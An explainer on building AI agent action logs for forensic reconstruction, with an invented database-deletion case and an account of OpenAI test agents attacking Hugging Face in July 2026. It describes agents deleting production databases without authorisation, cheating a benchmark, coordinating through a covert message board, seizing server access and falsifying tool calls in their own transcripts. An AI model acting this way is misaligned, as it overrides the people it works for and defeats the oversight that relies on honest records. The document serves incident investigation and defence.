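# Designing AI agent action logs for forensic reconstruction after an incident

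## What an agent's records are and what investigators ask of them

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools such as a command line, a web browser or a database connection. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent can delete files, send messages and spend money. When one of those actions causes harm, investigators have to establish what the agent did, why, on whose authority and what it affected, almost entirely from the records that survive. The *action log* is all the records that anyone keeps of an agent's actions, including entries that databases, cloud providers and other outside systems write.

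Whether an action log is good enough depends on choices people make long before the incident. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a goal of auditability, which means that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. It makes developers responsible for building logging that captures inputs, tool use, outcomes and reasoning, and deployers (the organisations that use the agent) responsible for configuring that logging for their own setting and protecting the logs.

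Specialists in digital forensics and incident response read such records, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance on both fields. NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* describes digital forensics as the application of science to identifying, collecting, examining and analysing data while preserving its integrity and a strict *chain of custody*, the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it. Forensic work proceeds from collection through examination and analysis to reporting. Incident response is the wider job of detecting, containing and recovering from an incident, and the current guidance from NIST (2025) treats it as part of managing cybersecurity risk in general.

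The forensic guide also warns that people can alter electronic logs, and tells organisations to be ready to show that theirs are intact. The basic tool for this is the *hash*, a short value that a program computes from data and that changes if the data changes. A *tamper-evident* log is built so that a checker can detect later alterations, even if nothing prevents them. *Anchoring* means depositing a hash of the log with an outside party, so that nobody can rewrite earlier entries unnoticed.

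### One action from start to finish

Suppose a retailer is about to move its customer database to a new host, and an engineer asks an agent to merge the duplicates and remove the test accounts first. About forty steps in, the agent deletes 4,312 customer rows, several hundred of which belong to real people.

Each turn of the loop begins in the *scaffold* (some developers say harness), the software that builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and returns the results. The scaffold combines the developer's standing instructions, the engineer's request, descriptions of the available tools, any saved notes and the results of earlier steps. In the retailer's case, the input now includes a page from the company's internal wiki, which the agent opened at step twelve and which contains the sentence "test accounts have no orders". The log should keep the whole input exactly as the scaffold sent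 it. The scaffold is the obvious choice for the *recorder*, the component that writes a log entry.

Real scaffolds may not store the assembled input. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis of OpenClaw* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) compared disk images taken before and after a series of actions by OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant agent, and found that OpenClaw does not. An investigator can approximate the input from settings and memory files, but someone may have edited those since. The missing record matters most when an attacker has planted text in the input, because manipulated context may exist only briefly and be gone after the incident (*Beyond Predictable Paths*, 2026).

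The model produces a reasoning trace and a tool call from this input. The *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before it acts. In this case, the model reasons that accounts without orders must be test accounts and that a script can remove them. The *tool call* is a structured request for the scaffold to run something, in this case the shell command `python cleanup.py`, which starts a script the agent wrote a few steps earlier. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes the reasoning as especially important because intent often appears there before any action reflects it.

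When the model runs on a provider's servers, the scaffold can record only what the provider returns. OpenClaw received the full reasoning as plain text from some models. Gruber and Hilgert report that the providers of current flagship models, such as Claude and Gemini, return summaries and an encrypted representation of the reasoning. The provider may therefore hold a fuller record than the company whose database the agent damaged.

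Next the scaffold dispatches the call. It parses the request, checks it against permission rules, may hold it for a person to approve, and passes it on. It can record the arguments, a unique identifier, the outcome of the check and the name of any approver. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends storing inputs and outputs for every component of the scaffold, including filters and parsing code, because the scaffold itself can be at fault. For example, a coding agent may fail to fix a bug because the scaffold did not pass it all the error messages.

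The command then runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment. The sandbox's operating system, or the host machine beneath it, can record which programs started, which files they opened and which network connections they made. The tool call shows only that the model asked for `cleanup.py`, but these records can show which version of the file ran and that it connected to the production database instead of a test copy.

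The database, which is the outside system here, then removes the rows. If the retailer has turned on auditing, the database writes its own entry with the statement, the login and the time, and some databases can also preserve the old values of each row. Ezell and colleagues ask developers to retain details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent uses it, which here means the customer table as it stood before the deletion. The database's entry is also valuable because the scaffold had no part in writing it.

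Last, the database returns a row count, which the scaffold passes to the model and appends to the *transcript*, the ordered record of one agent run with its instructions, reasoning, tool calls and returned results. OpenClaw's transcripts link each result to its call through a shared identifier, which also appears in a separate runtime log. Gruber and Hilgert note that a call that appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript can therefore indicate tampering. But OpenClaw's cleanup routine deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours, so an investigator who arrives two days later may have no runtime log to compare with the transcript.

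A run can contain anywhere from a handful of these steps to thousands, sometimes with sub-agents working in parallel. Investigators merge the entries from all the recorders into a *timeline*, a single list of events in time order. They cannot rely on running the agent again to fill gaps in the timeline. Gruber and Hilgert repeated identical actions under fixed conditions and got different traces. For example, the same request for a reminder could produce a scheduled job or an edit to a notes file.

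### Intent, attribution and blast radius

Many companies would have none of these records, only an application log, the running diary that ordinary software keeps. The retailer's has one relevant line:

`2026-11-03 14:07:22 INFO db DELETE customers rows=4312 user=app_svc status=ok`

The line is accurate, and it is enough for an engineer who wants to know whether the database is working. But an investigator has three questions and cannot answer any of them from it.

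The first question concerns *intent*, or why the agent did this and how that compares with what the engineer wanted. Intent here means the instructions and recorded reasoning behind an action, so the question doesn't require a view on whether a model has mental states. The engineer may have told the agent to delete every account without an order. The agent may have taken the rule from the wiki page, which was out of date, or an attacker may have put the sentence there. Or the model may have arrived at the rule without prompting. The repair needed and the person responsible differ in each case, but the log line is consistent with all of them. Gruber and Hilgert sort actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived by interpreting an ambiguous instruction, those it initiated itself, and those the evidence leaves indeterminate. The deletion falls in the last group if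 investigators have only the application log.

*Attribution* means identifying the agent run, model version, credential and responsible person behind an action. The retailer's web shop shares its login, `app_svc`, with a nightly maintenance job and the agent, so the log line doesn't show which of the three acted. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes responsibility in real deployments as a chain from user to agent to skill (an add-on package of instructions or code) to tool to service, possibly with a human approval along the way. Investigators can't trace an action back through this chain if the log names only the last link.

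Investigators also ask about the *blast radius*, which is everything the incident affected, including data read or changed, credentials exposed and systems reached. The count of 4,312 does not identify any of the customers, and it leaves out the delivery addresses and marketing consents that the database removed automatically because they depended on the deleted rows. The agent may also have done harm before the deletion, for example by printing the database password into a transcript that a dozen employees can open. Nian and colleagues distinguish coverage from recoverability. A log that records a database call without the query or the returned data covers the action, but investigators cannot recover from it what the action was.

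Missing fields can also prevent investigators from telling whether an agent broke a rule. Suppose the retailer requires a manager's approval for any deletion of more than a hundred rows. Nian and colleagues allow three verdicts on such a rule: the agent complied, the agent violated it, or the record is insufficient to tell. They show that if the log's format omits a field that the rule depends on, the record is always insufficient, however many events it contains. The application log has no approval field, so the retailer cannot use it to determine whether anyone broke the rule.

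A close counterpart to the invented case occurred on April 24, 2026. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, with one call to its cloud provider, Railway. According to Abdelwahab's write-up for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent had found an access token on the user's machine that was valid for the whole account. Railway's servers carried out the request as they would have carried out one from a person's command line or an automated deployment script. The request as Abdelwahab prints it contains a token and the identifier of a storage volume, but nothing that marks the sender as an agent. Only records on the customer's side could establish that nobody had told the agent to delete a database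 and that it did so as a step towards fixing something unrelated.

The extent of the damage was also unclear. PocketOS's founder reported that the database's backups had been deleted too, but the deletion had only made them look unavailable in Railway's interface, and Railway later restored all the data.

News coverage of the PocketOS deletion focused heavily on the agent's "confession", as did coverage of an earlier case. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives during a code freeze, then admitted when questioned that it had acted without authorisation. Investigators should treat these statements with care, because a model composes them after the event, in reply to a question, from whatever context it still has. They may be right, but they are not a record of why the agent acted.

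*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) recommends keeping generated accounts distinguishable from the records they refer to. In one test condition, Claude Sonnet read saved agent logs and found every value it was asked to locate. But in 26 of the 28 cases that required matching a citation to its source record, it asserted a match that the supplied records did not support. Twenty-two of those answers agreed with the complete reference, so a reviewer who checked only the answers would have passed them. A log designer can remedy this fairly easily by recording which identifier belongs to which record, so that nobody has to guess the link later.

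### Debugging, monitoring and evidence

Most teams that run agents already keep logs, usually for debugging and sometimes for live monitoring. Logs that work well for those purposes can still be inadequate for an investigation, because the information that can safely be lost depends on what the log is for.

| Purpose | What the reader wants | What it can afford to lose | What it cannot afford to lose |
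|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | The cause of a fault or a slow response | Most successful runs, long texts, old entries | Enough examples of the fault |
| Live monitoring | A warning in time to stop an action | Detail and history, once someone has dealt with the alert | Speed, and sight of the risky actions |
| Evidence | An account that survives a challenge | Speed and ease of searching | Consequential actions, their order, the links between them, proof that nobody changed them |

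Debugging records often omit information deliberately. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting traces, the step-by-step timing records that engineers use to find faults. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tell software makers not to capture model instructions, user messages or model outputs by default, because this content is often large and sensitive and may increase storage costs or create regulatory problems. Recording the arguments and results of tool calls is also optional. Under these defaults, the retailer's trace would show that the agent ran a shell tool at 14:07 and how long the tool took, but would not mention `cleanup.py` or the deletion. Many teams also keep only a sample of their traces and may discard the one from the harmful run.

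A monitor might have helped the retailer more on the day. A rule that holds any deletion of more than a hundred rows would have caught this one without the wiki page or the reasoning trace. After the incident, though, an investigator wants those two most.

Records used as evidence must meet the strictest requirements, and common practice falls well short of them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that most agents write a simple log file that malicious tools or skills can overwrite. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls the resulting failure audit opacity and treats it as a separate threat: a security team tries to reconstruct an incident from logs that are unstructured, incomplete and scattered, and that may have been altered. It proposes giving every decision a structured record with an identifier that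 links it to the rest of the workflow, so that an auditor can see which records are missing. A log with visible gaps can still serve as evidence, but a hidden gap is far more dangerous because an investigator may take the absence of an entry as proof that nothing happened. Nian and colleagues regard distinguishing a lost record from an event that never happened as an open problem, which may require explicit markers at the start and end of each phase of a run.

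One stream of events can serve all three purposes if the operator saves a copy for evidence before anyone samples, shortens or filters the events. OpenTelemetry's conventions describe an optional hook, operator-supplied code that can save such a copy. The hook receives the full instructions, inputs and outputs even if sampling drops the trace, and it can send them to separate storage with its own access controls. It can also modify the messages before the trace records them, so an operator who relies on it for evidence has to be able to show what it did.

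## Rebuilding a timeline, and what the July 2026 inquiry lacked

NIST's guide to forensic techniques, Special Publication 800-86, covers the general approach to building a timeline, which applies to agents much as it does to human intruders. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Three groups then reconstructed the events from different records, and their reports show which gaps in those records hindered them most.

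### From separate logs to one timeline

Investigators first list every system that could have recorded the agent's actions, copy its log, and note when they made the copy and what period it covers. For the retailer whose agent deleted 4,312 customer rows, the list would include the transcript, the sandbox's process records, the database's audit entries, the application log and the wiki's edit history. If investigators forget a source, they may not notice, because the timeline looks just as continuous without it.

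Next, investigators convert every time to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the standard against which local time zones are set. The retailer's application log records the deletion at `2026-11-03 14:07:22`, with no time zone. If the server keeps US Eastern time, that is 19:07:22 UTC. An investigator who applied the summer offset would get 18:07:22, an hour too early, because US clocks had gone back two days before the deletion. Keeping the original text beside the converted time lets a colleague check the conversion.

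The server's clock may also have been wrong. According to NIST's guide, a recorded time can be inaccurate because nobody synchronised the clock, the system stored the time too coarsely, or an attacker changed it. Investigators can measure a clock's error if two systems recorded the same exchange. Suppose the scaffold's clock is accurate, and the agent sent the database two queries too unusual to confuse with other traffic. The scaffold sent one at 19:02:10 and had the answer by 19:02:13, but the application log records it at 19:01:51, so the server's clock was between 19 and 22 seconds slow. The other query gives a range of 21 to 24 seconds. If the error was constant, it was between 21 and 22 seconds. Clocks also drift, so in a long incident investigators measure the error at several points and interpolate between them.

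The correction changes the story in this case:

| Recorder | Time as written | Corrected UTC | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | 19:07:41Z | 19:07:41 | Sends `python cleanup.py` to the sandbox |
| Application log | 14:07:22 | 19:07:43 to 19:07:44 | Deletes 4,312 rows from `customers` |
| Scaffold | 19:07:45Z | 19:07:45 | Receives the result |

Without it, the deletion appears to come 19 seconds before the agent's call. An investigator might then clear the agent and suspect the web shop or the maintenance job, which share the agent's login.

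Standard open-source tools do most of the merging. log2timeline, part of the Plaso project, extracts every time-stamped entry it can parse from disk images and log files into one store. Timesketch is a web application where investigators can search, label and annotate the merged entries together. If Plaso has no parser for a scaffold's transcripts, an investigator can convert them to a table and load it directly into Timesketch. Each row needs a message, a time and a description of what the time refers to. The description matters for agents because one tool call has several times: when the model requested it, when the command started and when the result came back.

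A merged timeline can hold millions of entries, most of them irrelevant. Investigators begin with *pivot events*, entries that clearly belong to the incident and contain something to search for, such as a login, a file name or a network address. For example, an investigator could start from the deletion, search backwards for `cleanup.py`, find the step where the agent wrote it, and from there reach the wiki page the agent had opened at step twelve.

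The resulting sequence is still a hypothesis, so investigators test it against rival explanations by checking for the records each would have left. For example, if the nightly maintenance job had deleted the rows, the scheduler's log should show it running at 19:07 UTC. If that log is complete and shows no such run, investigators can set the explanation aside.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular vulnerability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of these tasks have never been solved by any model, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. Each agent ran in its own sandbox with no direct internet access. But the agents shared Artifactory, a server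 from which they installed software packages, and agents had been using it to leave each other notes since May.

OpenAI had two warnings before the break-in. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. On July 4 the agents' traffic brought the server down, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the evaluations on July 7. It concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

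The agents soon found a new way to exchange messages through the rebuilt server, and late on July 8 one of them started what became the main board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there by July 13, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model, and the others ran OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

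At 09:41 UTC on July 10, an agent shared working Hugging Face credentials it had found on the internet. Agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on July 11 and first ran a command on one at 16:07 that day. Within 13 hours of that command, they had administrator-level access across several groups of servers. A large share of the agents stopped running at about 01:30 on July 12, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

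Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose agents were behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected its data. On July 20, while dealing with credentials its own investigation had found, OpenAI realised that the agents were probably its own, and it said so publicly a day later. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had reached was five datasets apparently connected to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark.

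### Three inquiries into the same events

Hugging Face had to reconstruct the attack from outside, without the agents' transcripts. The agents had taken over a sandbox on the internet that belonged to another company's customer and used it as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion, and matched the recovered actions with logs from its own servers. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the summary of the resulting timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13. The reconstruction therefore depended heavily on a machine that belonged to neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI, and whose logs could easily have been lost.

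OpenAI had the transcripts and its own server logs. Its report includes a table of key events, timed to the minute in UTC. The company investigated itself, although it hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

The third inquiry was more independent, but it depended on OpenAI for its data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Over three visits to OpenAI, they analysed a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning traces. They accepted no payment except free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period and questions they could cover, and it could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues say they point out every redaction that was important to their conclusions.

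The accounts agree closely on when the main events happened. Wijk and colleagues put the discovery of the credentials at around 09:40 on July 10, the first data extraction at around 04:40 on July 11 and the first command at around 16:00, all within minutes of OpenAI's times. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Wijk and colleagues took some technical details from the two companies' timelines.

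The accounts also disagree about the July 10 discovery, where OpenAI counts 14 valid credentials and Wijk and colleagues mention two. They differ by hours on when the agents took over the outside sandbox. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) puts the first commands with full administrator rights at 04:01 UTC on July 9. OpenAI's table puts the first commands of any kind there at 08:30 and the first confirmed administrator access at 11:34. A time-zone mistake is an unlikely cause, because it would usually shift the times by whole hours. Perhaps OpenAI dated the earliest evidence in its own records, whereas Hugging Face had logs from the sandbox itself.

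Because of such cases, every timeline entry should name the record behind it and state whether the time given is that of the event or of the earliest proof of it. Second-hand accounts introduce further discrepancies. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists OpenAI's first enquiry to Hugging Face under July 16, a day earlier than OpenAI's report does.

The inquiries also reached different conclusions about motive. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions, but the agents' reasoning suggests that most mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation would score their work. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 had scoring as their main concern, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators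 did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they considered the two motives hard to separate. Still, Hugging Face could not have tested the scoring explanation without the reasoning traces.

### How the missing transcripts changed the findings

In the third inquiry, Wijk and colleagues began with about 80 transcripts, less than a third of the evidence they eventually received. They got the rest only because they kept asking and OpenAI kept inviting them back.

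| Visit | Transcripts | Message board entries |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, then the full 1.2 million on the last day |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | 1.2 million |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | 1.2 million |

(Most of the 1.2 million entries are fragments of files, which is why they amount to only about 70,000 messages and files.)

OpenAI had assembled the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the vulnerabilities the agents used. A sampling check after the second visit showed that these transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a much simpler search for any ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that mentioned the message board's location. It returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

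The results differ so much because a search for known intrusion steps finds agents whose behaviour investigators already understand, while a search for a shared resource finds everyone who used it, including agents doing things nobody has thought to look for.

The smaller set also led the investigators to mistake "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing on the board, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and usually meant an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others. They could not trace most messages to their writers and readers, or work out how the large projects had developed, until they knew this. On the same visit they discovered that agents had falsified some of the tool calls in the transcripts.

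To make the better search easy to run, the system should index the servers, accounts and files that the agent touched in each run. Investigators could then find every run that used a given server during a given week. Wijk and colleagues sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data on August 3, after their first visit. OpenAI replied that reconstructing all of it would take substantial additional time, and they agreed to continue with the 285 and describe the limitation. A victim or regulator with less goodwill from the developer might have had to end the inquiry at that point.

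### Repairing the missing times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for the actions in between. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that reconstructing those timestamps was not feasible within its time and computing constraints. The order of a single agent's actions was clear from its transcript. But to understand how hundreds of agents had influenced each other, the investigators had to know whether one agent acted before or after another.

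The investigators used clock readings that the agents had come across by chance. An agent might have run a command that prints the date, or received a web response containing the current time, often through internet access it was not supposed to have. A script extracted these readings and rejected any that conflicted with the order of the transcript or with its start and end times. In some cases, the investigators also used the time of an agent's first post on the message board.

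Between two readings, they assumed that every message in the transcript took equally long. If message *a* has the time *t(a)* and message *b* has the time *t(b)*, then a message *k* between them gets the time

*t(k) = t(a) + (t(b) − t(a)) × (k − a) / (b − a)*

For example, if the clock read 12:00:00 at message 200 and 12:10:00 at message 240, the estimated time for message 210 is 12:02:30. This is reasonable if the agent worked at a steady pace. But if message 205 was a command that ran for eight minutes, message 210 came after 12:08, and the estimate is more than five minutes early. Before the first reading and after the last, the investigators extended the line only if at least four nearby readings fitted it well. Otherwise they used the transcript's approximate start or end time.

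To test the method, they removed one known reading at a time and estimated it from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 checks, the median error was about 12 seconds, 90% of errors were below about a minute and 99.8% were below five minutes. Almost 300 estimates were off by five minutes or more, the worst by about nine hours.

The real errors are probably larger than these figures. Clock readings tend to cluster, so the test mostly covers stretches where another reading was close by. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not measure errors well where readings are sparse or near the start and end of a transcript, and that some estimated times there may be off by hours. As an outside check, they also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The ten clock readings in this sample were correct to within a few seconds, and the ten interpolated times to within a few minutes.

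This is accurate enough for a chart of activity per hour, but often not for deciding which agent did something first. On the busiest day, July 11, Hugging Face recovered 7,677 actions by noze's count, or one every 11 seconds on average, so an error of 12 seconds can reverse the order of neighbouring actions by different agents. Wijk and colleagues had this problem with the falsified tool calls. Three agents seemed to have succeeded before the agent whose method later spread, but the investigators could not rule out that their own inaccurate times had created this impression.

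Investigators can recover part of the order of events without a clock, because an agent can only read a message after another agent has posted it. Tracing messages from writer to reader therefore establishes the order of some pairs of actions, but not of actions that no message connects.

### What to record instead

OpenAI was able to look up exact times for 20 actions, so some system must have held them. The trouble was that they were not in the transcripts, and adding them afterwards for every action in more than a thousand very long transcripts was too much work. The scaffold can avoid this by writing three short fields into each entry as the action happens: a UTC time, a sequence number and a trace identifier. For the retailer's fateful tool call, the start of the entry might look like this:

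`time=2026-11-03T19:07:41.218Z run=7c1e seq=83 trace=9f2ab4 event=tool_call_sent`

The Z marks the time as UTC. The timestamp should include fractions of a second and come from a clock that the machine regularly synchronises with a time server. The scaffold should write one entry when it sends a tool call and another when the result arrives, because a single time cannot show that a command ran for eight minutes. Occasionally logging the clock's estimated error would also save investigators from working it out from matching exchanges.

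The sequence number goes up by one with each entry in a run. It preserves the order when two entries have the same time, or when a correction sets the clock back. It also reveals gaps. If number 84 follows number 81, two entries must be missing. Most of the transcripts in the July inquiry had lost a small amount of activity, partly because of container resets. The investigators had to infer this from messages on the board that they could not find in the sender's transcript.

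A sequence number cannot show that entries are missing from the end of a run, so each run also needs a closing entry with the reason it ended. Wijk and colleagues never established why so many agents stopped at about 01:30 on July 12. They had not seen agents discussing a shared deadline, so they doubted that the agents had all run out of budget. They suspected that an outside process had stopped them, but did not check the ends of those transcripts to confirm this. A closing entry from whichever system ended the runs would have recorded the reason.

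The trace identifier links records across systems. The scaffold creates one for each task and passes it to any sub-agents, to the sandbox and to every internal service that the agent calls. If each of them logs the identifier, investigators can gather all the entries for a task without guessing from the times which ones belong together. This works only among systems that record the identifier. Hugging Face had no reason to store an OpenAI identifier, and an agent that breaks into another company's systems will rarely pass one to them. To match records between companies, investigators still depend on accurate clocks and on details that both sides happen to have recorded, such as credentials and host names.

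### Using AI to read the logs

Even complete records would have been too long for people to read. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian reposts passages in which Hugging Face calls reconstructing 17,600 actions by hand impractical. The few actions that mattered were hidden among thousands that failed.

Hugging Face had AI agents go through the action log, rebuild the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. The company estimates in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that this took hours instead of the usual days. AI also helped it read what the attackers had encoded. According to noze, a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, and decoding the traffic revealed the rest.

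Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own servers, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in-house. Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble with filters at OpenAI until the company gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters, access they describe as crucial. Few investigators can expect such help from a developer, so an organisation that runs agents should choose a model for forensic work in advance and test it on logs that contain attack commands.

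Cost can also be a barrier. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in credits over six days, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI supplied the credits and, between the first and last visits, raised their limit on text processed per minute tenfold. This spending let them cover more material than they otherwise could have in the time.

The investigators acknowledge that one AI analyst overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and that nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could but had to accept much of the analysis without verifying it. They believe that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of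 the errors.

Bias was harder to detect than plain mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the AI analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the submission. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. Where possible, investigators should use a model that was not involved, or at least have one repeat the most important parts of the analysis.

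The instructions investigators give the model also affect its answer. One AI search found that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of cheating the scorer, gave about 50%. Anyone who reports such a figure should also publish the instructions used to produce it.

Better identifiers would make the AI's work much easier to check. In several footnotes, Wijk and colleagues admit that they had lost track of which agent wrote a quoted passage, or could not confirm that an agent had carried out a plan. They noticed these problems only after leaving OpenAI's offices, where the transcripts were. If every AI finding must cite the run and sequence numbers of the entries it relies on, a person with access to the log can look them up in minutes.

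Citations do not help investigators find what the AI missed. To measure how much it overlooks, they can compare its output with known answers, as in the test of the reconstructed times. A person closely reads a sample of transcripts, and the AI searches the same sample. The falsified tool calls show why this check is needed. An early AI search for deception missed them. A later search aimed specifically at tampering led the investigators to at least 96 transcripts that contained them, but it still missed a case they already knew about.

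## What to record for each action

A time, a sequence number and a trace identifier place an entry in the timeline. The rest of the entry has to record the action's content, which passes between the scaffold, the model and the sandbox several times. Software can alter the content each time it passes, for example by trimming a long input, repairing a malformed tool call or cutting a result short. The log should therefore keep both what each component received and what it passed on.

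### The fields

The most important field is the exact input, meaning the text after the scaffold has filled in its templates and added any retrieved documents. In EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues note that the public advisories omit the information needed to pinpoint how and why the agent complied. Investigators would need the email the agent ingested, the intermediate prompts and the agent's outputs.

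If a provider hosts the model, the scaffold should save the exact request it sends. The provider's server then adds formatting that only the provider can record. A company that runs its own model can also save the formatted text.

Most of each step's input repeats the previous step's, so the scaffold can store each message once and record each input as a list of message hashes. It can also store the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the tool definitions (the descriptions of the available tools) once and refer to them by hash. A hash is useful only while the text it refers to is kept. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends treating prompts, tool schemas and safety policies as versioned assets, with a record of who changed each one and when. Its audit trail covers a system's whole life, including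 approvals and waivers, rather than individual actions. With hashes in the action log, an investigator can trace a harmful action to the prompt in force and then to the person who changed that prompt.

The scaffold should save the model's output before parsing it, along with the reason the model stopped, because an output cut off at the length limit may be missing its last condition or warning. The entry should also include both the model name the scaffold requested and the name of the model that answered, since a provider can redirect a general name to a new version. The provider's name can also be misleading, since OpenTelemetry warns that several services accept requests in OpenAI's format but run models from other companies.

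The settings include the length limit, any random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Some providers also return an identifier for their server configuration. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI offers one because identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time.

Each tool call needs two fields. The first holds the call as the model requested it, and the second holds the command as the sandbox executed it, including the script's contents, the working directory and the database address. An approval needs the approver's name, the time and exactly what the approver saw, because a manager who approved "remove test accounts" has not necessarily approved deleting 4,312 rows.

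If the scaffold retries failed calls automatically, the log should record each attempt as well as the total time. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) advises developers to time a model call and its retries as one operation, because otherwise a rejected request followed by a success looks like a single fast call. Separate entries for each attempt are needed particularly for tool calls. If a deletion times out and the scaffold sends it again, both attempts may have removed rows.

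*Compaction* and *memory writes* happen between tool calls and are easy to leave out of a log. Compaction replaces older parts of a long run with a summary so the input stays within the model's limit. A memory write saves a note that later runs will read. Both change what the model receives from then on, so each should have its own entry with the text before and after the change.

### The deletion written out in full

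The retailer's deletion has two entries, one for the call and one for the result. Two shorter entries record a compaction earlier in the run and a memory write after the deletion.

```
schema: agent-action/1.0
time: 2026-11-03T19:07:41.218Z
run: 7c1e   seq: 83   trace: 9f2ab4
event: tool_call_sent
requested_by: engineer u-2207
model_requested: agent-large
model_answered: agent-large-2026-10-14
settings: temperature=1.0 max_output=8000 seed=none
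system_prompt: sha256:5b1f...     (text stored)
tool_definitions: sha256:c07a...  (text stored)
input: sha256:e94d...             (text stored)
output: sha256:20c6...            (text stored)
stop_reason: tool_call
call_id: c41   attempt: 1
requested: shell {"command": "python cleanup.py"}
check: rule=allow-python result=allowed
approval: none

schema: agent-action/1.0
time: 2026-11-03T19:07:45.006Z
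run: 7c1e   seq: 84   trace: 9f2ab4
event: tool_result_received
call_id: c41   attempt: 1
executed: /usr/bin/python3 /work/cleanup.py
script: sha256:8d3e...            (text stored)
database: customers-prod   credential: app_svc
started: 2026-11-03T19:07:41.304Z
ended: 2026-11-03T19:07:44.871Z
exit_code: 0   error: none
raw_result: "deleted 4312 rows"
returned_to_model: "deleted 4312 rows"

seq: 62   event: context_compacted
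replaced: steps 1-10              (text stored)
summary: sha256:41aa...           (text stored)

seq: 93   event: memory_written
file: notes.md
before: ""
after: "Test accounts have no orders."
```

The two short entries would carry the same schema, time, run and trace fields as the others, and a production version would need more detail on identity and the affected rows. Still, the retailer can learn several things from these entries that it could not learn from the application log. The stored input contains the wiki's sentence about test accounts. The permission rule allowed any Python script, so it could not have caught a deletion inside one. The entry lists the approval as `none`, so the retailer can conclude that the deletion broke its rule requiring a manager's approval.

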